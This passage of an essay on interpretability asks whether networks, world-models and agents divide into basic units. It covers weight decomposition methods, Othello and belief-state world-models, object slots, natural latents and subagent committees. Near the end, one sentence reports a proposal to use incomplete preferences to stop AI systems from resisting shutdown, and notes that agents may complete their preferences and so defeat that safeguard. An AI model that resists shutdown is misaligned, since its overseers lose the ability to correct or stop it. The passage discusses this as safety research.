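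Another test would be to train autoencoders with larger dictionaries and new random seeds. If the latents correspond to atoms, their number should stop growing once each atom has one, and the same latents should return in every run. If they are tiles, they should become narrower as the dictionary grows, and their boundaries should shift between runs. Weekdays and months are poor subjects for this test because both accounts predict a latent for each of the seven days or twelve months. The orientation of a curve has no such landmarks, so if its latents kept returning at the same angles and stopped increasing in number, that would favour atoms. A levelling-off alone would not be enough, since variation in radius can also stop an autoencoder from adding tiles.

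## Do a network's weights divide into a fixed stock of mechanisms?

An autoencoder can keep dividing a curve into more latents because its only task is to reproduce activations, which are the results of the computation that a network's weights perform. A layer that rotated the circle of weekdays would contain one rotation, however many latents an autoencoder found for the days. Some researchers therefore divide the weights instead, hoping to find the network's *mechanisms*, the parts that each do one job.

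### From activations to weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for vectors that add up to it. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but they still form one vector. Removing that vector should make no difference on inputs where the network doesn't use the fact.

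A network's weights can be split into components that sum to them in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues add two requirements. The network must need few components for any one input, and each component must be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions. Their method, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, estimates how much each component matters for an input, keeps the k components with the highest estimates, and trains those to reproduce the network's output. It found the intended mechanisms in three small artificial networks. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, the user had to guess k, and such estimates of importance are often poor.

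*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) used smaller pieces, each belonging to a single weight matrix. Each piece is a *rank-one* matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors. It turns an activation x into (v·x)u, a multiple of u that depends on how far x extends along v. To find out which pieces matter for an input, the method removes pieces at random and checks whether the output changes.

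One test network stored five features in two dimensions. The method could use up to 20 pieces but used five, one for each feature. The researchers then inserted a layer that copies its two-number input unchanged, and the method found two pieces for it. Two is the right number, since a single rank-one piece cannot copy a whole plane. But any other perpendicular pair would work equally well.

Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. The attribution-based method had divided its output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that were active together, so Bushnaq and colleagues regard the whole matrix as one mechanism. They attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. When the penalty on using pieces was too strong, their own method also produced about 100.

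### Testing pieces by removing them

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a whole language model. Their method, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

They call the rank-one pieces *subcomponents*. A matrix may have more of them than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Training pushes the subcomponents towards four requirements:

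- They sum to the original weights. Δ is whatever they leave out, and training penalises its size.
- Any one input needs only a few of them. A second network predicts the *causal importance* g of each subcomponent at each position in the text, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (necessary), and training penalises high values.
- Removing the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the model's output almost unchanged.
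- Each one is simple. Rank-one form goes some way towards this, and a further penalty discourages subcomponents that are necessary on many inputs.

The third requirement does most of the work. To test it, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, m can take any value from 0 to 1. Training compares the altered model's output with the original and penalises the difference.

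Letting r differ between subcomponents matters because two of them might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing only one changes the output but removing both does not. Both are then necessary, but a test that removed all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at once would miss them. There are too many combinations to try them all, and random ones can do little damage on average even if a few do a lot. VPD therefore also runs an optimiser that adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents to limit that error.

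The number of subcomponents a prediction seems to need depends on how the others are removed. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest subcomponents that would produce "her" with all the others removed. They found six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895. But when an optimiser chose which of the others to remove so as to lower that probability, it fell below 0.0005. A search for a set that also held up under this kind of removal kept 150 subcomponents, and the optimiser could still lower the probability to 0.443. The six can produce "her" on their own, but the full model uses many others too.

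The full decomposition also meets the third requirement only approximately. After 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's was 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. After 160 steps, it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, and they don't know how much to demand. In superposition, each circuit that the input doesn't meaningfully use adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels. An optimiser could ruin the output by removing only the unused circuits whose noise is negative.

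### Why needless splitting does not pay

Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a mechanism that acts on a plane and needs two subcomponents. A method designed to use fewer active subcomponents per input might replace the two with many specialised ones, each pointing towards a different activation, and mark only one as necessary for each input.

In numbers, let the mechanism copy the plane, and let four pieces copy the directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. For the input (1, 0), the first piece alone gives the right output. But the other three are supposedly unnecessary, so the test may leave any of them in place. With the 45-degree piece also present, the output is

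(1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5)

which is too long and points the wrong way. Halving all four pieces makes them sum to the correct matrix, but then (1, 0) needs three of them, and most inputs need all four. With two perpendicular pieces, no input needs more than two. A sparse autoencoder faces no such test, because nothing in its training switches on latents that its encoder has left off.

There is also a pressure in the other direction. A rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs, and dividing it would not reduce the number of pieces each input needs. The penalty for frequent use is there to break up such pieces. If a subcomponent is fully necessary at s positions in a batch of text, the penalty is proportional to

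s log₂(1 + s)

One subcomponent with 1,000 uses adds about 9,970 to the penalty, while two with 500 uses each add a total of about 8,970. Dividing a subcomponent therefore lowers this penalty if its parts can work separately, but the removal test penalizes the division if they can't. Where division stops depends partly on how heavily the researcher weights the penalties.

### A count that stays flat

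The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert between words and vectors. The main run allowed for 38,912 subcomponents across the model's 24 weight matrices, of which a typical position in a text needed 205. Keeping only the necessary subcomponents raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had achieved after 12% of its training. The decomposition thus captures much of the model's behaviour, but far from all of it.

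The number of subcomponents in use barely changed when training was repeated with 0.5, 2 and 4 times the standard capacity. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. The quality of the reconstruction and the number of subcomponents needed per input also stayed about the same. By contrast, *transcoders*, which imitate a layer's computation with sparse latents, used nearly all of their latents whether the dictionary held about 4,000 or about 32,000.

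This is better evidence of saturation than any autoencoder has provided. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that the count stays flat for a smaller language model and for artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew. Even the smallest run had room for 19,456 subcomponents, nearly three times as many as it used, so all four runs lie on the flat part of the curve. A run with room for only 3,000 would show what the method loses when it has too few subcomponents.

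Their second check is less convincing. They counted a match when two units' output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one match in the large one, which suggests splitting. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But a subcomponent with no match also counts as unsplit, and the comparison between seeds suggests that many had none.

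### The same number, different pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds, found the most similar counterpart for each unit in another run, and averaged the similarities:

| Units | Average similarity to best counterpart |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents, direction written (u) | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, direction read (v) | 0.52 |
| Whole subcomponents (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
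| Per-layer transcoder latents, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, usual training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder latents, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |

The subcomponents are much more consistent than untrained ones, which score 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 for the whole piece, but they are far from being the same each time. Transcoders with their usual training fill whatever dictionary they have, yet their latents recur more reliably than VPD's fixed number of subcomponents. The number of pieces can therefore be fixed without the pieces being unique, as with the layer that copies a plane.

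If different seeds only produced different axes within the same mechanisms, grouping the subcomponents should have brought the runs back into agreement, but it barely did. The grouping method may be at fault, since its authors did not tune it carefully. They also suspect that there may be no single correct decomposition, and that a range of them could describe the network equally faithfully.

### Attention without heads as units

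VPD improves on older units most clearly in attention. At each position, a head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from each earlier position. The better the two match, the more information the head takes from that position. The same matrices hold the weights for all six heads in a layer, so one subcomponent can affect several heads.

Most query and key subcomponents in the model's second layer have sizeable weights in every head. This alone is weak evidence that mechanisms span heads, because nothing in the method confines a subcomponent to one head. Removing subcomponents is a better test. One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous word, and earlier researchers would have called it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that match most strongly at short distances. When they removed the query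 subcomponent, attention to recent words fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect.

The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, active mainly on punctuation and line breaks, to direct attention to boundaries in the text. A job can therefore be spread over several heads, each of which may also take part in other jobs. Some jobs are more local. A pair of subcomponents that detects phrases such as "it is" operates mostly in one head and partly in a second.

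### Where the advantage over transcoders disappears

When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting those units. This comparison favours VPD because it is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match the output of each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. The best transcoders raised the prediction loss by 0.18 under the conditions they were trained for, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

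The transcoders did much worse under other conditions. When some that had been trained on the original model's activations instead received activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders, the increase in loss was about 3. VPD's figure hardly changed. A transcoder can evidently achieve a low loss by compensating for a particular pattern of errors, without computing what the layer computes. VPD is less able to do this because its subcomponents are parts of the original weights. These subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the latents of ordinary transcoders if causal importances below 0.1 are ignored.

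### What does the flat count show?

The count shows that VPD doesn't divide mechanisms just because it has capacity for more units. It is harder to say what the 6,500 to 7,000 units are.

The subcomponents in use account for only part of the weights. Rebuilding a matrix with 768 independent rows exactly takes at least 768 rank-one pieces, so the 24 matrices would normally need at least 18,432. One query matrix has only 15 subcomponents in use. The rest of its weights make little difference on the text the researchers used, but some might matter on other text. The number in use also depends on the cutoff, and when it is based on average causal importance instead of frequency of activation, about 10,000 subcomponents were in use in the main run.

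Nor does the rank-one form show that the units are indivisible. Bushnaq and colleagues chose that form in advance, and no nonzero matrix has a lower rank. Yet a rank-one matrix can be a sum of others:

(1, 1; 1, 1) = (1, 1; 0, 0) + (0, 0; 1, 1)

with semicolons between the rows. What keeps a subcomponent whole is that dividing it would raise the training loss. It is at most a simple of a kind, relative to the data and the penalties. According to the researchers, too weak a penalty on frequent use tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more unrelated jobs, so a count can be flat at each setting and still differ between settings. Some subcomponents in the main run also look divisible. One that helps to predict "her" is active on female names and on various scientific texts.

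The settings can also mislead in the other direction. Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of the excess splitting in the 50-neuron network to a flaw that let the multiplier m fall below zero. Once this was fixed, a strong penalty divided the output matrix less readily.

Many mechanisms presumably need more than one subcomponent, so Bushnaq and colleagues also group subcomponents that the model tends to need together. A setting, α, determines how often they must be needed together to be grouped. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and two single subcomponents are equally common. By the researchers' approximation, α = 6 merges the two if each is needed in about half of the cases where the other is, while α = 60 requires about 90%. The number of complete mechanisms therefore depends on the choice of α, which the count of ungrouped subcomponents doesn't determine. The researchers call components that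 meet their requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts the philosophical premise that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### Larger models

Researchers have published demonstrations of parameter decomposition on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The largest of these is one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have public sparse autoencoders, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

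The one comparison on larger models is discouraging. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models. A language model then had to pick, from five texts, the one that did not belong with a subcomponent. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2 Small, but only 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. Removing the VPD subcomponents most closely linked to a feature was no more precise than removing random ones.

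Cao and colleagues tested VPD against their own method, which scored 57% to 68%. VPD needs extensive tuning, and its designers meant it for whole models, so it may have failed because of how it was set up for single matrices. The rival method's success is little evidence about whether the stock of mechanisms is fixed. That method gives each rank-one piece its own latent, which switches the piece on and off, and it drops the requirement that unused pieces be removable in any combination, so a larger dictionary could divide the pieces further.

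*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) adapts VPD to find only the subcomponents that matter for a chosen set of texts. This version could need little enough compute to use on larger models, but it cannot be used to count the mechanisms in a whole network.

A convincing test would decompose a whole model of several billion parameters at several capacities, starting with one that is too small, and repeat this with more varied text, different penalties and new seeds. If the number of pieces rose with capacity, the earlier flat count would look like a peculiarity of small networks. If the number stayed flat but the pieces changed from seed to seed, researchers could check whether the pieces still spanned the same subspaces. If they did, the network would use a fixed number of directions but have no fixed set of pieces.

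## Does a world-model have basic objects?

A network's representation of the world might have a fixed set of pieces even if its weights do not. For example, a network that has learned a board game could represent each square separately, however many mechanisms it needs to do so.

### What it takes to have a world-model

Giving the right answers is not enough for having a world-model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, mention a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Their definition concerns what happens inside the network. Let w be the state of the world, such as a living room, and α(w) the input it produces, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's camera image. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into an activation. Finally, φ(w) is a simplified description of the world,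 such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this world-model if some function g can read the description from the activation:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Both g and φ must be simple, because a complicated enough g could extract anything the activation determines. Researchers often require g to be linear. The world-model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. The definition doesn't specify how the description divides into parts.

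### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied OthelloGPT, a network trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given a picture of the board. The study used *probes*, small models trained to read a property from the network's activations. Non-linear probes could tell whether a square was black, white or empty much better than linear ones.

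Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed for whether each disc belonged to the current player or the opponent, instead of its colour. In their tests, linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, and non-linear ones reached 98.7%. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6%.

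A little algebra shows how this could happen. For a given disc, let s be 1 if it is black and −1 if it is white. Let t be 1 if black is the current player and −1 otherwise, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

m = st, s = mt, t = ms

If the network has one direction for m and another for t, a linear probe can add them but can't multiply them, so it can't compute s. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time over a full game, close to the accuracy of the linear probes for black and white.

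Any two of colour, turn and ownership determine the third, just as any two of the three lines in the plane generate the third. We can therefore describe ownership as a combination of colour and turn, or colour as a combination of ownership and turn, without changing the information. Ownership is the better unit for describing this network's activations because later layers can recover it with a weighted sum. The failure of the first linear probes was evidence against one choice of units, but it did not show that the board had no linear representation.

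The network also uses these directions. When Nanda and colleagues added a direction to change a disc's owner, the network's predictions averaged 0.10 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the added direction. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with predictions made from summaries of the moves, without computing which discs had turned over. The case for a world-model was strongest when the probes used the labels "mine" and "yours".

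It is less clear that squares are the basic objects. Researchers trained the probes on squares, so the probes could only return squares. When Robert Huben and others looked for board features with sparse autoencoders in 2024, they found only 9 of 180. Nanda and colleagues also found directions for discs that had just turned over. Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it may have shortcuts that don't need every square.

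Some versions of the network don't represent the board consistently. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Keyon Vafa and others on a version trained on championship games. It would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another that led to the same board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that training directly favours features that help predict the next move, which would leave squares that don't affect the legal moves less securely represented. But *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar board features. Many networks may therefore share squares as units, even if they represent some squares only as well as the game requires.

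### Beliefs in a triangle

An Othello player can work out the whole board from the moves, but many situations leave an observer uncertain. Suppose a hidden process has three states and produces a token at each step. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

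Write the belief as a row of probabilities η. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of probabilities that the process produces x while moving from one given state to another. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. At first, an observer thinks each of the three stages equally likely. Seeing a 1 rules out the first stage and makes the second twice as likely as the third. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 that the next digit is random and 1/3 that it is the fixed 0. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random digit, so the next digit must be 0.

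This process leads to only a few different beliefs, but another, called Mess3, leads to infinitely many. Each of its three tokens, A, B and C, maps the triangle to a distorted copy within the original. Beliefs after sequences ending in A therefore form one copy of the whole pattern, beliefs after sequences ending in BA form a copy within that copy, and so on. Together, the beliefs form a fractal, with detail at every scale.

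Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from its 64-dimensional activations. The predicted beliefs formed the fractal in a plane. The regression still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it failed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

The fractal's detail at every scale concerns the values that a belief can take, like positions on the circle of weekdays, so it has little bearing on whether the representation has simples. Even the ideal fractal is not gunk, because it contains points.

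The two coordinates matter more because they show that an endlessly detailed set can fit in a space that divides into lines after one step. But nothing so far shows which lines are the right ones. The regression identifies the plane and the arrangement of beliefs in it, without showing that the three hidden states, the corners of the triangle, have any special role that would make them the basic objects. It would have worked equally well if the network had stored a stretched or slanted copy of the fractal. Shai and colleagues also point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same data, though they expect networks to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one.

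A world-model can also be spread across layers. For another process, with 36 possible beliefs, no single layer represented the beliefs well, but all the layers together did. The network distinguished even beliefs that imply the same probabilities for the next token, presumably because the differences matter for predicting later tokens. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a transformer trained on Mess3 had a second fractal partway through its computation, markedly different in structure from the fractal of beliefs. The intermediate steps may therefore use different units even when the final representation matches the theory.

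### Keeping independent processes apart

If the world contains two independent three-state processes, there are nine combinations of states. A belief about both consists of nine probabilities that sum to 1, which requires 8 dimensions. Keeping a separate belief about each process requires only 2 + 2 = 4. For N processes with d₁, d₂, …, d_N states, the numbers of dimensions are

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

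separate: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

Separate beliefs lose information unless the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its members. Suppose someone knows that two coins match but not which side is up. Each coin has a 50% chance of being heads, just as it would if the coins were unrelated, so separate beliefs about each coin leave out the fact that the coins match.

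Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and combined their outputs into a single token at each step. Each of the 432 possible combinations had its own token, and nothing about a token revealed that it combined five outputs. A joint representation of the processes would vary in 242 dimensions, and a separate, or *factored*, one in 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed. The subspaces for different processes were nearly perpendicular. Larger transformers, with 480-dimensional activations, also learned factored representations, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the factoring.

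Factoring loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens so far, even if they influence one another. Transformers also factored a chain of five processes in which each depended on the ones before it.

The researchers then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer who can't tell which tokens are random will have correlated beliefs about the five processes, because each random token is misleading about all of them at once. When 20% of tokens were random, the activations stayed close to the number of dimensions of a factored representation. At higher rates, they first shrank to about 10 dimensions and expanded later in training.

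Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards factoring even when factoring makes predictions worse. That is plausible, but training may make the largest improvements first, and learning about each process separately probably gives the largest one. A direction with little variance can also matter for predictions, so the low dimension count at 20% doesn't show that the network didn't use the correlations.

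Independence offers a principled way to divide a world-model. The number of states in a process is the product of the numbers of states in its independent factors, so a process with 12 states can have at most three factors with more than one state each, since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. A three-state process can't divide into smaller independent processes, because 3 is prime. It is a simple in this sense, even though the plane that represents it contains many lines.

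Independence does not always give a unique division, though. If a and b are the results of two fair coin tosses and c is whether they match, any two of the three are independent and together determine the third. Changes over time can single out one pair. If each coin independently has a 10% chance of turning over at every step, a and c change together on 9% of steps, whereas independent changes would coincide on only 1.8%. The same is true of b and c, so only a and b are independent processes.

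### Cars or wheels

In these experiments the researchers knew the processes because they had created them, but photographs come with no list of the processes behind them. *Object-centric learning* trains networks to divide a scene into *slots*, vectors each meant to represent one object. In the most common method, Slot Attention, a fixed number of slots compete for patches of the image, and the network is trained to reconstruct the image or its features from the slots.

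Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues varied the number of slots for scenes that needed about 11 slots (*Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*, 2023). Networks trained with far too many slots split objects up, and changing the number after training did not fix this. Networks trained with about the right number did well even when given extra slots later. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) reports that in photographs, models with few slots tend to group related objects together, while models with many slots divide objects into parts.

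Recent methods give researchers more control over how a scene is divided into slots. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (Moon, Seong and Heo, 2026) shows a video in which an earlier method divided one car among several slots. Its own method starts with two slots and adds more where the reconstruction is poor. This reduced such splitting, although the researcher still sets the schedule. *CTRL-O* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) lets the user ask for a particular object in words, because some tasks need the whole car and others need a wheel. Adding the request to a slot's starting vector led the slot to the right object 8% of the time. Further changes, including a training penalty for slots that didn't match their requests, raised this to 61%.

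Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, compared ways of dividing the same kind of image features. One network first found 7 objects and then looked for four parts within each. The researchers measured how well the slots agreed with people's outlines of objects, on a scale with a maximum of 100, and how well a language model answered questions using them:

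| Division of the image | Agreement with outlined objects | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 7 slots | 39.9 | 47.45% |
| 35 slots | 20.3 | 48.09% |
| 7 objects and 28 parts | 37.6 | 48.41% |
| No slots | – | 49.28% |

Dividing the features into seven slots matched the outlined objects most closely, but 35 slots worked slightly better for answering questions, and undivided features worked better still. On another set of images, 35 slots matched the objects better than 7 did. The network located only 2.2% of the parts people had marked. As Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues observe, a chair could count as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces, and the training objective doesn't single out any of these.

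In *HSA*, Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one network to divide scenes at three levels, from foreground and background down to individual objects, using labels for 10% of the data. They argue that such a hierarchy can't emerge without supervision because people invented the categories. They seem right about the category names, but evidence other than labels might still favour some boundaries over others. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest using video, since things that move together often belong together. But motion might not settle which level to use, because a wheel travels with its car and also turns separately.

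### Units that different minds share

Perhaps the right units are the ones that any two observers of the same world would have in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this must happen. They use "latent" for a hidden variable in an observer's model of the world, not for an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Given two observations X₁ and X₂, a hidden variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

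- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ)P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas comes close to satisfying both conditions. One can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, the detailed state of one portion provides almost no information about the state of a distant portion.

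Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable is a natural latent, and Bob's may be any variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable then determines Alice's, because either observation alone determines Alice's variable and Bob's accounts for everything the observations have in common. Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee, since Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and each would have to determine Alice's. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable determines the other. These results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

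This is a good argument for shared units, but it doesn't show that they are indivisible. If two photographs of the same bicycle have only its colour and make in common, the pair "colour and make" is a natural latent. Colour alone is not, because the photographs still share the make once the colour is known. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation and the largest that satisfies redundancy, so it includes everything the two observations share. It may therefore have parts by content that are not natural latents themselves.

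One could isolate colour by comparing the first photograph with one of a different make in the same colour. The units that emerge therefore depend on which observations one compares, and the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide what they observe. The theorem also does not determine the internal structure of a natural latent, because any one-to-one recoding is equally natural. In Othello, for example, the pair of ownership and turn would be as natural as the pair of colour and turn.

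Some observations have no natural latent. If two random bits agree 90% of the time, a function of the first bit can always equal a function of the second only if both functions are constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the bits dependent.

The theorem also leaves open how a network stores what it shares with another. Bob's variable might determine Alice's only through a complicated calculation, just as OthelloGPT's activations determine a disc's colour even though a linear probe can't read it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents directly, but they don't prove it. The partial match between the features of the Gemini and Nemotron embedding models is at best weak evidence for their suggestion.

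## Does an agent divide into indivisible agents?

Two systems can share a world-model and still pursue different goals, so we cannot infer how an agent divides from how its world-model divides into objects. A *simple agent* is an agent with no proper parts that are themselves agents.

### Ever stupider sub-agents

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky described the mind as a large collection of small processes. A child who builds a tower of blocks might rely on one process to start the tower, another to add blocks and a third to determine when to stop. The adding process relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky called all these processes agents, but he thought the lowest-level ones did jobs that need no thought, so they would hardly count as agents in the sense used here.

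Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that a hierarchy of agents within agents has to end in parts that are not agents. If we explain how someone recognises a face by imagining a little person in the head who recognises it, we have explained nothing. We make progress if we replace the little person with a team of stupider ones, and each of those with a team of still stupider ones, until the jobs are so easy that a machine could do them. On this view, the machine's parts may divide forever, but none of them are agents.

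An endless series of agents within agents involves no obvious contradiction, but it would never explain agency in terms of anything else. In a network the series has to end anyway, because a network has finitely many parts, but it's less clear where. For Dennett, a system is an agent to the extent that we can usefully predict it by attributing beliefs and goals to it, and this presumably gradually becomes less useful as the parts become simpler.

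To look for simple agents more exactly, we need a rule for when several agents make up a larger one.

### Committees with a veto

Economists often describe an agent by a utility function, which gives every option a number so that the agent prefers options with higher numbers. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) considers someone who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. This person always refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. No ordinary utility function describes this, because the person would make one of the swaps if the two pizzas had different numbers, and would be willing to make either if the numbers were equal.

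A committee of two can behave this way if each member has a veto. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. Neither objects to adding a topping, but each blocks a swap that would remove its favourite. Wentworth argues that any preferences over finitely many options behave like those of some committee whose members each have a veto, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. He also gives the example of a market, whose traders will never spontaneously agree to redistribute their wealth, so the market's overall holdings can depend on its history as well as on current prices.

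Under this rule, an agent with a complete ordering of the options counts as simple if no member is ever indifferent between two options. The committee prefers one option to another only if every member does, so each member must share all of the committee's preferences. If the committee's ordering is complete, every member must have that same ordering, so the agent has no members except copies of itself.

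An agent with an incomplete ordering divides into complete ones, but not always in a unique way. Take an agent with no preference among a, b and c. If it has two members, they must disagree about every pair, so one ordering must be the reverse of the other. There are exactly three ways to do this:

- a > b > c and c > b > a
- a > c > b and b > c > a
- b > a > c and c > a > b

The agent's choices fit each of these pairs equally well. Like the plane, which divides into lines in many ways, the agent has more than one division, though only a finite number.

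The pizza committee violates the assumption about indifference, because the member who cares only about pepperoni is indifferent between plain cheese and mushroom. If we allow such members, even a complete ordering such as a > b > c divides. One member wants only to have a, the other wants only to avoid c, and together they veto every swap to a worse option and no others. The simple agents are then those that sort the options into just two classes, good and bad. The division into simple agents is not unique either. A committee with no preference among a, b and c could consist of three members who each have a different favourite, or three who each want to avoid a different option.

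An agent can also behave like a committee without containing one. A short program that swaps pizzas only when no topping is lost would make the same choices as Wentworth's committee, but no part of it would have preferences of its own. Wentworth guesses that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with one another, but his mathematical argument doesn't show this. One reader of his post worried that we must either accept "agents all the way down" or give up the concept of agency. Dennett's account avoids that choice because the committee's members can consist of things that are not agents.

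### Why a committee might become one agent

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that many such committees would not last. In their example, John and David must agree on a pizza. John ranks pepperoni first, mushroom second and anchovy third, while David ranks anchovy first, pepperoni second and mushroom third. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. If they can't switch directly from mushroom to pepperoni, they may get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

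They can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose they expect a chance to change mushroom to anchovy on 10% of occasions, and anchovy to pepperoni on 20%. John promises never to veto the first change, and David agrees to let a coin toss decide whether he gives up his veto on the second. Each change then happens on 10% of occasions. They have anchovy as often as before, but they have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which suits them both. Wentworth and Lorell argue that groups will keep making such deals until nobody can gain from another one, and that by then the group acts as if it had a single utility function.

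If John and David act on one complete preference ordering, they no longer count as two agents under the committee rule. Under the stricter version of the rule, the group is simple, even though it still contains two people. A rule that identifies an agent's parts only by the agent's preferences can't distinguish this group from one person.

The argument doesn't cover every committee, because a strict gain requires one option that the group prefers to another, and a third that it will not exchange for either. Neither the agent with no preference among a, b and c nor the original pizza-eater meets this condition. Wentworth and Lorell treat such agents as already having a utility function, with some options tied.

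The members must also be able to keep their promises, because David will still dislike losing his anchovy when the time comes. They must agree about how likely each offer is, and they somewhat oddly plan ahead when making the deal but not when trading. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge these problems and present the argument as a sketch. The argument matters in practice because Elliot Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to stop AI systems from resisting shutdown. If agents tend to complete their preferences, that safeguard might not last.

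### Pooled beliefs

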